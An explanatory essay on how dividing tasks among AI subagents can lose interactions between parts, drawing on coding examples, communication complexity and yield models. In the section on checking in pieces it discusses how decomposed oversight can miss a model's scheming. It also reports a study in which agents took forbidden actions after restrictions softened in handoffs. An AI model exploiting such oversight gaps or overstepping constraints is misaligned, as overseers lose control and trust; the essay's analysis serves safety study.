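# How splitting a problem among AI agents can hide the interactions between its parts

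## What gets lost when a problem is split among agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, takes an action such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. For large tasks, developers often use several agents at once. One divides the work, others do the pieces, and the first combines the results. People have organised offices and building sites this way for centuries, and most of them know the typical failure, in which sound parts don't work together.

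A model's *context* is everything it can draw on at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its searches. A context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (chunks of text, usually a little shorter than a word). A *subagent* is an agent that gets one part of a task and a separate context, and returns a result. The *lead agent* splits the task, briefs the subagents and combines their results. A *handoff* is the transfer of a brief to a subagent or of a result back to the lead agent.

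### One task, from split to merge

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the research feature in Claude, an AI assistant, handles a user's question about companies that make AI agents. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes a brief for each subagent. The subagents search the web in parallel, judge what they find, and return lists of companies. The lead agent merges the lists and decides whether to send out more subagents. A final agent adds the citations.

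Much depends on the briefs the lead agent gives its subagents. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent wrote briefs like "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic's engineers concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

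The brief matters so much because a subagent has little other information. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. According to the company's *Create custom subagents*, it gets the main agent's brief, some details of its working environment and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions. It doesn't get the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read. The main agent then receives only the subagent's final report. The exceptions include a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, and some agents that can send each other messages while they work.

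Subagents are meant to summarize what they read, often drastically. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and passes on 50 to 100. The rest is usually unnecessary, but some details matter only in combination with another subagent's material, which the first subagent hasn't seen when it decides what to keep.

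### A fact that no single part contains

An *interaction* is a fact about the whole that depends on two or more parts together and that nobody can see in any one of them. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a paper that introduces a benchmark for coding agents working in parallel, give a very small example. A program reads and writes prices in a database. One programmer adds a cache, a store of recent answers that saves the program a trip to the database. Another programmer, who has not seen the cache, adds a function that changes many prices at once. With the variables renamed and comments added, the code looks like this:

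```
# Programmer A adds a cache
def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:         # first request: ask the database
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]            # later requests: reuse the stored answer

def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)         # discard the stored answer

# Programmer B adds a bulk update
def bulk_update(prices):
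    db.update(prices)             # writes to the database only
```

Merge the two changes and run three calls, starting from a price of 100 and an empty cache:

| Call | Price in database | Price in cache | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| get the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | none |
| get the price again | 80 | 100 | 100, should be 80 |

Neither programmer made a mistake. A's change is correct by itself because prices change only through `update_price`, which clears the cache. B's change is also correct by itself, since without A's cache every answer comes straight from the database. Each change passes its tests, and the version-control software merges them without reporting a conflict because their text does not clash. Together, they break the rule that every price update must clear the cache. A's change introduced that rule, so B could not have found it even by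 reading the whole original program carefully.

Xia and colleagues count a test failure as interference between two changes only if the test passes with each change alone and fails with both together. The same definition extends to more than two parts, but it is harder to apply there because some problems appear only when three or more parts are combined. Suppose three departments each want to spend 40 out of a budget of 100. Any two requests fit, but all three total 120. Checking ten parts two at a time takes 45 comparisons and still misses every problem of this kind. Covering every group of two or more would take 1,013 checks.

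### Unassigned, dropped, unrecognised

Now suppose a lead agent had given out the two programming jobs. It could lose the interaction in three ways.

The interaction may be *unassigned*, meaning no one had the job of looking for it. The lead agent tells one subagent to speed up price lookups with a cache and another to add a bulk update, but asks no one to check that every way of changing a price also clears the cache. Both subagents then follow their briefs exactly. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a test of how well models write instructions for other agents, describes briefs that look clean but lack the background the subagent needs. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents that work for different people or organisations. Lead agents with a full directory of their peers often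 contacted none of them, and whether they did depended mostly on whether the task's wording named the documents a peer held. Conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements also changed or disappeared when one agent delegated work to another.

An interaction is *dropped* when a worker knows half of it but leaves that half out of its report. Suppose the first subagent did work out that any later code that writes a price must clear the cache, but reported only that it had added caching and that all tests passed. The report is true, but it doesn't tell the lead agent that later code must clear the cache. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether fixed restrictions survive when one agent summarises its work for the next, and found that they sometimes disappear or soften into caveats. Under one kind of summary, the receiving agent took the forbidden action in 30.8% of 120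 episodes. Longer chains add to the risk, and Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, down to five levels. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss in such chains to agents summarising earlier summaries. That loss went away when each agent wrote its summary from the original record instead.

Finally, the interaction may go *unrecognised*. The first subagent reports that prices now come from a cache, which `update_price` clears. The second reports that `bulk_update` writes new prices straight to the database. The lead agent has both reports in its context, a few lines apart, but merges the code without noticing the conflict. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes this as a weak point of the whole design: if a security subagent finds a flaw that is relevant to another subagent's architecture review, the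 lead agent has to notice the connection itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues have a category for agents that never draw the conclusion from a contradiction in their own records.

These cases need different remedies. One proposed remedy is a *tension-extraction step*, a separate step that lists where the partial results conflict or affect one another before anyone writes the combined answer. This could well catch the unrecognised case, but if it reads only the reports, it can't catch the dropped case, because the missing half is not in them. Better briefs are little help to a lead agent that already has both halves. The categories also overlap in practice, as when no one had the job of looking for an interaction and the lead agent also missed the one in front of it. Telling them apart takes the subagents' full logs, because the finished answer looks the same in every case.

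### Checking in pieces

People also split work to check it. *Decomposition-based oversight* means judging a piece of work by checking its parts separately and combining the verdicts. It is most appealing when the work is too large or too difficult for one person to judge as a whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the basic scheme as breaking the judgement into easier questions, having people answer them, and passing the answers up. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that several well-known proposals for supervising AI rely on decomposition, including factored cognition, which replaces one hard question with many small subquestions, each answered with little context.

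If one reviewer checks the cache and another checks the bulk update, both will correctly approve their parts. If the program passes whenever every part passes, it will ship even though it charges 100 for something that costs 80.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a larger version of this. Ten research papers might each offer evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), yet all rest on the same untested assumption about how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose each paper has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten papers mislead about once in ten million cases, but if the one-in-five chance belongs to the shared assumption, all ten mislead one time in five. A reviewer who reads only one paper can't tell these cases apart. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when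 no two of them depend on each other, as in the budget problem.

Conflicts between parts may be even harder to find when agents split up checking than when they split up building. A subagent that builds something returns at least a summary of it, but a reviewer may return only "pass", and comparing two passes can't reveal a conflict.

### Why split at all

The usual reason for splitting a problem is that a single context fills up. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, warns of "context pollution", where useful information disappears under test logs and search results, and "context rot", where performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. There is decent evidence that longer contexts hurt performance. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, collect a range of studies, including one in which eleven of thirteen models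 fell below half their short-text score once the text reached 32,000 tokens. Those were older models, and the decline varies a lot by task. A fresh context relieves the overload, but each handoff loses some information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) calls the argument for splitting to relieve full contexts "plausible and nearly universal", but disputes that splitting gets more findings into the final answer.

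Speed is a weaker reason to split a problem among agents than it seems. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but it was comparing against its own earlier system, which searched one step at a time. Anthropic later wrote that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task and often take longer overall, and that their main benefit is thoroughness.

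Missing context is an advantage in a reviewer, because an agent that has not followed the work does not inherit its assumptions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for this kind of independent review.

The standard advice is to split a problem only where the parts barely depend on each other and to keep tightly coupled work with one agent. This is sensible, but it assumes that whoever splits the problem can identify the dependencies beforehand. For example, a cache and a bulk update look like separate features until the merged program returns the wrong price.

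### How often, and compared with what

The *conditional rate* is how often a split system loses an interaction in tasks built to contain one. The *prevalence* is how often this happens in ordinary work. The prevalence is roughly the share of ordinary tasks that contain an interaction multiplied by the rate of loss in those tasks, so a high conditional rate is compatible with either a low or a high prevalence. For example, a system that loses nine interactions out of ten fails this way in 0.9% of its work if one task in a hundred contains an interaction, and in 27% if three in ten do.

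Even that multiplication makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the interactions that researchers build into tests may be harder or easier to spot than those that arise on their own. Xia and colleagues state that the failure rates on their constructed tasks do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Records of real work come from conditions closer to ordinary ones, but nobody has marked the interactions that everyone missed, and reviewers may have fixed others before they were recorded.

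*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports failure rates that are conditional on how its tasks were chosen. Its benchmark uses *hidden profiles*, group tasks in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong choice and the facts only one member holds point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks and kept the 57 that its agents, before any discussion, answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This is the right filter for studying the failure, but it leaves only tasks where the split matters, so the results cannot show how common such tasks are.

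A team may fail because its members never pooled the information they had, or because the problem was too hard for anyone. To separate the two, an experiment needs a *whole-view baseline*, the result when one agent or person sees all the material at once. On three initial tasks, Li and colleagues found that people in groups with divided facts chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, while people who had every fact from the start chose correctly 60.4% of the time. The split can therefore account for about 22 percentage points of the errors, and the rest would have happened anyway. For agents running GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%, a gap of 50 points.

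Measuring what splitting loses requires a fair single-agent baseline. If the split version uses several times as many tokens, the comparison mixes the effect of splitting with the effect of extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same reasoning budget and found that a single agent usually did better, except when the researchers had corrupted its context badly enough. A single agent whose context is overfull is also a poor baseline, because its struggles make the losses from splitting look smaller than they are. The cleanest experiments therefore use problems that fit comfortably into one context, although people have the least reason to split those problems.

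## When a property of the whole can be recovered from its parts

An experiment measures what one team of agents loses by splitting a problem. For a few simple kinds of interaction, mathematicians have proved limits that apply to any team, however capable its members. These proofs cover less than they first appear to, and theory also gives good reasons to expect splitting to work much of the time.

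### Two bits

Agent A sees the result of one fair coin toss, and agent B sees the result of another. Each result is recorded as a bit, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The question is whether the two bits differ, which logicians call their *exclusive-or*.

| A's bit | B's bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose A sees a 0. B's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance that the bits differ is still one half, as it was before A looked. The same is true if A sees a 1, or if B looks instead. Checking one part alone can't help, because a single bit carries no information about the answer. This is true for any number of parts. If ten agents hold one random bit each and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, someone who has seen nine of the bits still has to guess.

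A can easily fix this by sending its bit to B. The interaction isn't hard to find, but both bits have to reach the same place. One of them is lost if a reviewer returns only "pass" or a subagent leaves its bit out of its report.

The argument also requires each bit to be equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit is 1 only one time in ten, the bits differ 18% of the time overall but 90% of the time when A holds a 1, so A then has good reason to report a problem. Real parts are probably more like these uneven bits. A reviewer who sees a new price cache can suspect that code they haven't seen writes prices without clearing the cache. The exclusive-or example proves that an interaction can be completely invisible in the individual parts, but not that most interactions are.

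### Two lists

Reporting one bit is easy, but suppose A has a list of the database records its change will alter, and B has a list of the records that must stay the same for its change to work. The lead agent needs to know whether any record is on both lists. Computer scientists call this problem *set disjointness*. It belongs to *communication complexity*, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds only part of the input.

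Each list can be written as a string of *n* bits, one for every record in the database, with a 1 if the record is on the list. The lists clash if some position has a 1 in both strings. A can always let B check for a clash by sending its whole string, which takes *n* bits. In the worst case, any method that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of lists needs a number of bits proportional to *n*. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), credit the theorem to 1992 work by Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger and by Razborov, and recommend it as the one result to remember from the field.

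The theorem's bound holds even if the agents use randomness and send messages back and forth as often as they like. The version in *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) also allows them unlimited computing power, so making them more intelligent would not help. According to *On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage* (2014), the bound still holds when the lists are guaranteed to share at most one record, so it covers the case of a single clash between two long lists.

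Short lists cost less. If each list has at most *k* records, the cost is proportional to *k*, however large the database. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the method, which Håstad and Wigderson devised:

1. The agents share a long sequence of random sets, each containing about half the database. A finds the first set that contains its entire list and sends that set's position in the sequence. A random set contains all *k* records with probability 1/2^*k*, so the position is typically around 2^*k* and takes about *k* bits to write down.
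2. B crosses off every record outside that set, since A can't have it. If the lists are disjoint, this removes about half of B's list.
3. B does the same in return with its shorter list, and they continue. The messages shrink along with the lists, which keeps the total proportional to *k*.

A record on both lists never gets crossed off, so the agents can conclude that there is a clash if the lists stop shrinking.

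This method depends on replies. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) reports that with only one message, the requirement rises to about *k* log *k*. The direction of the message can matter far more. Suppose B's list has only one record. If A has to send a single message without hearing from B, the message's length must be proportional to *n*, because B's record could be any record in the database. If B goes first, it sends the record's number, about 20 bits for a database of a million records, and A looks it up. A subagent that returns one report and then stops is in the same position as A when it can't hear from B, which is a decent argument for keeping subagents available for questions after they report.

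The 100-token summary in Anthropic's customer-service example can carry at most about 1,700 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, and ordinary prose carries much less. So if the lists are long enough, a summary of that length cannot always reveal a clash, however it is worded.

The theorem concerns the worst case. If the two lists are statistically independent, the communication needed falls to around √*n*, according to *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (2026), but lists from two halves of one task are unlikely to be independent. Real lists also have structure that the worst case lacks, so "everything in the billing folder" can describe thousands of files in five words. Some comparisons need little communication whatever the data. Agents can check whether two long records are identical by exchanging short random fingerprints of them,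 and the communication needed grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) contrasts this with the disjointness bound. The theorem also assumes that the agents already know what question they are trying to answer. Bandwidth wasn't the problem with the price cache, since the programmer who added it could have described the danger in one sentence.

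### Agreement two by two

Name mappings can pass every pairwise comparison and still conflict, as the three budget requests did. Suppose a company's sales, billing and support departments each keep a customer list, and separate entries on the same list are always separate companies. Three agents match the lists, each working on two of them:

- "Acme" in sales is "Customer 17" in billing.
- "Customer 17" in billing is "Acme Ltd" in support.
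- "Acme Ltd" in support is "Acme Holdings" in sales.

| Mappings taken together | What follows | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales–billing, billing–support | Acme, Customer 17 and Acme Ltd are one company | yes |
| Billing–support, support–sales | Customer 17, Acme Ltd and Acme Holdings are one company | yes |
| Support–sales, sales–billing | Acme is Customer 17, and Acme Ltd is Acme Holdings | yes |
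| All three | Acme and Acme Holdings are one company | no, sales lists them separately |

Any two mappings could be right, but all three can't be.

*Global Coherence* (Xin Heng, 2026) gives a general account of such cases. It defines a *world* as a complete possible state of affairs and an agent's *view* as the part of the world that its context contains. Each world has its own set of valid actions. A team can go wrong in two ways. In *aliasing*, two worlds that require different actions produce the same views. In *non-realizability*, the views match wherever they overlap, but no possible world fits all of them, as with the customer lists.

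Heng's main theorem, on aliasing, is that a team can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every combination of views, some action is valid in all the worlds consistent with those views. The condition is necessary because the team's action depends only on what it sees, so it must use the same action in every world that looks the same. The condition is sufficient because the team can choose the shared valid action whenever one exists. When *k* worlds look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, even a randomized method has a worst-case success rate of at most 1/*k*. For agent A with its one bit, *k* is 2, so the bound is 1/2.

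Agents who only talk among themselves therefore can't learn anything that their combined views didn't already contain. More reviewers and longer discussions don't change this. But if the combined views contain the answer, Heng classes a wrong decision as a failure of protocol, since a better exchange of messages would have avoided it. The case of the cache and the bulk update was a failure of this kind, because the two programmers had all the information they needed between them.

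Whether pairwise checks can catch views that don't fit together depends on the shape of the overlaps between parts. Heng's smallest example has three yes-or-no facts and three checks: A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Any two checks can succeed together, but all three can't. If the overlaps form a tree, with no loops, pairwise checks are enough, a theorem that Heng takes from database research of the early 1980s. If there is a loop, some set of constraints will pass every pairwise check and still be impossible to satisfy as a whole. A lead agent that holds all the shared facts turns the network into a star, which has no loops, and Heng thinks this is why the lead-agent design often works. A lead agent that receives only summaries doesn't hold those facts, so it has only a partial view, like the other agents.

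The pairwise checks pass because they compare what each agent considers possible. If the agents had to commit to definite values, such as 1 for all three facts, the A ≠ C check would fail. Heng also makes this point, but adds that agents usually exchange plans, constraints and ranges.

Checking larger groups quickly adds work. Ten parts have 120 triples on top of their 45 pairs, and a hundred parts have 161,700 triples on top of their 4,950 pairs. No fixed group size is always enough. For example, ten parts can form a ring in which nine links require neighbours to be the same and one requires them to differ. Every group of nine or fewer parts is consistent, but the full ring is not. Heng proves that for any fixed group size, there is a puzzle of this kind whose inconsistency the checks would miss.

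These counts overstate the work needed, though. Someone who has all ten links can find the contradiction by going around the ring once. For links that work in both directions, such as same-or-different labels or unit conversions, a connected network of *n* parts and *m* links needs only *m* − *n* + 1 comparisons. Ten parts with a link between every pair need 36 comparisons, fewer than the 45 pairs. (Choosing a repair is harder. Finding the fewest links to change is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large network.) Most of the effort in finding a contradiction goes into collecting all the links in one place, in a form that lets someone follow them around a loop.

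None of this shows how often interactions are hidden in ordinary work. Heng found hidden collisions in 23 of 45 public networks of name mappings, but one would expect loops in a task like matching names.

### Why splitting often works

Herbert Simon gave the classic reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that most complex systems people meet are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that elements within a component affect one another strongly, while the components affect one another only weakly. One example is a building that loses no heat to the outside, with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform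 throughout the building.

Simon concluded that each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, here through the average temperature of each room. Once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's behavior. This is ideal for a subagent that writes short summaries, because the detail it leaves out does not affect the other agents' work.

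Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all the systems one could think of, but he argued that they are common in nature, partly because complex things evolve faster when they are built from stable components. He also suggested that many systems without this structure might exist and mostly escape our notice because we can't understand them.

Interactions that are weak on average can still include one that matters a great deal. The cache and the bulk update share one database table and one rule about it. This is a weak connection by most measures, but it is enough to make the system charge a customer the wrong price. The heat example avoids this problem because a small leak produces a small change. If one cubicle had a fire alarm set to go off at 60 degrees, a small leak from the next room might decide whether it rings. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog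 post on Simon's later work, also names non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability.

Whoever splits a task has some choice about where the boundaries go. David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program. The program reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional division follows the steps of the processing, with modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. Parnas preferred a division in which each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others call its functions to get each character. Changing how the program stores lines in memory then means changing only one module, rather than every module as in the conventional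 division.

Parnas pointed out that the finished program could be identical either way. The division still affects how much each programmer has to know about the others' work, and a lead agent decides this for its subagents when it writes their briefs. By this standard, the lead agent in the cache example divided the work badly, because both jobs depend on how the program stores prices. Parnas would advise giving price storage to one subagent and having every other part of the program access prices through that subagent's code.

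The paper offers little evidence for its advice. It relies mainly on one tiny program, with further support from a translator project and a "subjective judgment" that the preferred version is easier to understand. The advice has still become standard in software. A bigger problem for agents is that it starts with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change. An experienced programmer can often write that list for a familiar kind of program, but a lead agent facing an open research question may not know the important decisions until the subagents have reported.

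### Writing the assumptions down

Some parts depend on each other wherever the boundary goes. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique from program verification, makes it possible to check them separately anyway. Each part comes with a guarantee, together with the assumptions about the other parts under which the guarantee holds. In the simplest case the argument runs:

1. If the rest of the system satisfies X, part A guarantees Y.
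2. Part B, which is the rest of the system, guarantees X.
3. Therefore A and B together guarantee Y.

One checker can establish the first line by looking only at A, and another can establish the second by looking only at B. Verifiers say that B *discharges* A's assumption.

In the cache example, Y is "a lookup returns the current price" and X is "any code that changes a price also clears its cache entry". Once X is written down, the person checking the bulk update can see that `bulk_update` breaks it and report the conflict without having read the cache. The same method works for shared budgets. If three departments share a budget of 100 and have written quotas that add up to 100, each can check its own spending against its quota, and the total will stay within the limit.

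If A's figure is right as long as B's is, and B's is right as long as A's is, both can still be wrong. Verifiers usually deal with this circularity by ordering the claims in time, so that each guarantee relies only on what the other part did at earlier steps, and by checking the starting point separately. Two research reports that rely on each other's conclusions have no such order.

The method saves communication when a short rule can replace a long list. For example, the rule "Clear the cache whenever you change a price" covers every price in the database. But there may be no shorter way to express "Nobody else may touch these 10,000 records" than to list the records, in which case the disjointness bound applies again.

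But this depends on someone having written X down. X was true when A's programmer added the cache, so the programmer had little reason to think of it as a condition and would naturally have written "a lookup returns the current price", without the "if". A's checker, working from the original program, would approve that claim, and B's checker would have no rule to test. Both parts then meet every written obligation, and the merged program still returns the wrong price. The logic of the three lines is still valid, but the first line is wrong because it omits the condition.

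More checks against the same documents don't help. In Heng's example, an instruction cuts a team's budget from $10,000 to $5,000, but nobody enters it into the system. Every agent still records $10,000, so all the views agree and every consistency check passes.

Heng's own safeguard for agents that change shared data at the same time has a similar gap. Each agent records what it read, and the system rejects the agent's update if any of those items has changed since. The system won't detect a change to something the agent relied on but didn't record. For a language model, a complete record would include everything in its context that influenced the decision, such as a supplier's quote it read five turns earlier, and it's hard to see how anyone could be sure nothing was left out.

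Simon noticed the same weakness in outlines. An outline has room for relations among the main parts and within each part, but it has no natural place for a link between a detail of one part and a detail of another, and people tend to lose such links. Descriptions also save space by leaving out whatever is absent. When an interface document lists no dependency between two parts, the parts may be independent, or perhaps nobody looked, and a checker who has only the document can't tell which.

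## Models that put numbers on what splitting loses and saves

Worst-case limits on summaries show that a split can lose an interaction. A developer choosing between one agent and several also needs to know how much an ordinary split loses, and how much a single overloaded agent would lose anyway. Several recent models estimate these losses in terms of overall success or the number of facts that survive, so applying them to interactions takes extra assumptions.

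### Three places to lose part of the score

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied texts too long for a model to read reliably in one go. Each worker reads one chunk and reports on it, and a manager combines the reports. The team's *fidelity* is its score as a share of a perfect score, and it is the product of three factors:

- *Task fidelity* is the share of a perfect score that an ideal manager could get from the best possible reports, given the limits on their format and length.
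- *Aggregator fidelity* is the real manager's score from those best possible reports, divided by the ideal manager's score from them.
- *Model fidelity* is the real manager's score from the workers' actual reports, divided by its score from the best possible ones.

Suppose the factors are 0.6 for the split and the reports, 0.9 for the manager and 0.95 for the workers. The team's fidelity is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.51. Perfect workers would raise it only to 0.54, and adding a perfect manager would raise it to 0.6. Raising it further would require a different split or fuller reports.

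A lost interaction can lower any of the three factors. It lowers task fidelity if the reports have no room for one half of the interaction, model fidelity if a worker had room for its half but left it out, and aggregator fidelity if the manager had both halves but missed the connection.

The product always holds because the intermediate scores cancel, so it makes no predictions by itself. Nobody can observe the best possible reports, so Xu and colleagues varied the chunk size and inferred from the scores which factor mattered most. They describe three regimes. In the trivial one, neither splitting nor length does much harm. In "brain fog", a single model does so badly on the long text that splitting helps. In the "silo effect", the task needs connections across chunks that the reports don't carry, and better workers can't make up for what's missing.

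The scores below are for Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens, the most it accepts:

| Task | Whole text | 1,000-token chunks | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the fifth-smallest number in a list | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
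| Name a masked speaker in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

With a good chunk size, splitting helped on four of the five tasks. It also let the small GPT-4o mini beat the larger GPT-4o on the number task, 0.55 to 0.33. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, since it takes the best of seven chunk sizes. Splitting didn't help on the masked speaker task, where the clues lie in how characters talk to each other across the script. Smaller chunks generally made results worse, and overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference. But the model named the speaker only 18% of the time even with the whole script, so splitting didn't cause most of the failures on this task.

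In the number task, a good brief can preserve information that splitting would otherwise lose. If the question is which number is second-smallest overall, a worker that returns only the second-smallest in its chunk may leave out the answer. With chunks of 3, 8, 9 and 5, 6, 7, the workers would return 8 and 6, but the right answer is 5. Xu and colleagues had a planning model write the briefs, which instructed each worker to return its two smallest numbers. This works because the planner could infer from the question alone what the manager would need.

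The same paper proves that splitting must outperform a single model on long enough texts if the single model's loss (the negative logarithm of its score) grows more than proportionally with length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. The data support the first assumption only for some models. When the text doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama's loss on key lookup grew about 20-fold, but GPT-4o's loss on the number task grew only 1.8-fold, and GPT-4o scored 1.00 on key lookup at every length. The study's main models all date from 2024. A newer model that handles long texts better would gain less from splitting, but the silo effect would remain.

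### How many findings reach the answer

Rong He's *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) models how many individual findings, such as retrieved facts or test results, survive into the final answer. The expected number is called the *yield*. In the model, when an agent summarises *b* findings, each survives with probability *C* × *b*^(−δ). *C* is the chance that a finding survives when it is the only one, and δ, the crowding exponent, determines how fast the chance of survival falls as *b* grows.

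For a task with *N* findings, the yield follows in three steps:

1. A single agent reads all *N*. Each survives with probability *C* × *N*^(−δ), so the yield is *C* × *N*^(1−δ).
2. With two tiers, √*N* subagents summarise √*N* findings each, and a lead agent summarises their reports. A finding must now survive twice, each time with probability *C* × (√*N*)^(−δ). Multiplying these gives *C*² × *N*^(−δ), and the yield is *C*² × *N*^(1−δ).
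3. In general, *k* tiers yield *C*^*k* × *N*^(1−δ).

The total loss from crowding is the same however many tiers there are, because smaller groups lose less at each summary but their findings pass through more summaries. An extra tier therefore only multiplies the yield by *C*, which can't exceed 1. Subagents also have to understand their briefs. If each does so with probability μ, the yield becomes *C*^*k* × μ^(*k*−1) × *N*^(1−δ). The exponent on μ is *k*−1 because a single agent needs no brief.

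Rong He estimated the crowding exponent from 600 logs of a research agent that searched the web and then chose pages to read. The more pages the agent had already found, the less likely it was to use a new one. Among pages with 6 to 12 reading opportunities left, it used 11% of those that arrived among 5 to 15 others, but only 3% of those that arrived among more than 250. The fitted exponent is 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38. Comparing pages with similar opportunities left is a sensible control, but it doesn't rule out that late search results often repeat what the agent already knows, in which case ignoring them loses nothing.

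The estimate of *C* is weaker. It comes from 550 searches that returned a single result, after which the agent's next turn mentioned that result's address or title 57.1% of the time. That turn is not a subagent's summary, and the measure counts a loss even when the agent rightly ignores a useless result or uses a fact without naming its source. The third constant, μ = 0.939, means that about one brief in sixteen goes wrong. It is based on a dataset of multi-agent failures in which the evidence comes from essentially one system. Multiplying 0.571 by 0.939 gives 0.536, so on these figures an extra tier loses nearly half the findings.

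The benefit of depth, on this account, is protection from errors. A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, but a mistake in the lead agent's context stays there for the rest of the task. If each item that enters has a probability ε of being wrong, a single agent's context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. With two tiers, the lead agent takes in only √*N* reports, so the exponent falls to √*N*. For 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, the formulas give:

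| Tiers | Findings that survive | Chance of an error-free lead context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two tiers are best here, and the optimum rises only slowly, to four tiers for a million findings. But the 82% holds only if a report that condenses ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. If one wrong finding out of ten spoiled the report, the lead agent's context would stay free of errors with probability (0.98^10)^10, the same 13% as before, and the benefit would disappear. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, since subagents catch some errors and pass on others. Rong He concedes a different fault, that the formula treats any error as total failure, and reports that by this formula 70% of real coding sessions should have used subagents, when only 7.8% did.

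Adding the cost of tokens brings the prediction closer. At equal spending, two tiers deliver more findings than a single agent once a task needs about 403 findings. Depending on the estimates, between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions are big enough to benefit from splitting. In the logs, agents tended to delegate near the start of a session, and a filling context made delegation slightly less likely. Delegating early can hide interactions, because the agent divides the task before it has learned which parts depend on each other.

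The yield formula treats each finding separately, but an interaction involves at least two. Suppose the two halves of an interaction go to different subagents, and each half has a 0.571 chance of surviving its subagent's summary, independently of the other. Both halves then reach the lead agent with probability 0.571², or about 0.33. For an interaction with three parts, the probability that all three arrive would be about 0.19. When a search returned ten results rather than one, the agent carried forward only 35% of them, which would lower the probability for two halves to about 0.13.

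All the problems with *C* also affect these numbers, which depend on a strong assumption of independence. If each half still has a 0.571 chance of arriving, the chance that both arrive could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.57, depending on whether the subagents tend to keep their halves in the same cases. More importantly, half of an interaction often looks unimportant without the other half, so a subagent may be more likely to leave it out than a typical finding. But if the brief asks for it, it could be very likely to survive. The safest conclusion is that a system can pass on most individual findings and still lose most of the pairs.

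### The cost of a long context against the cost of a handoff

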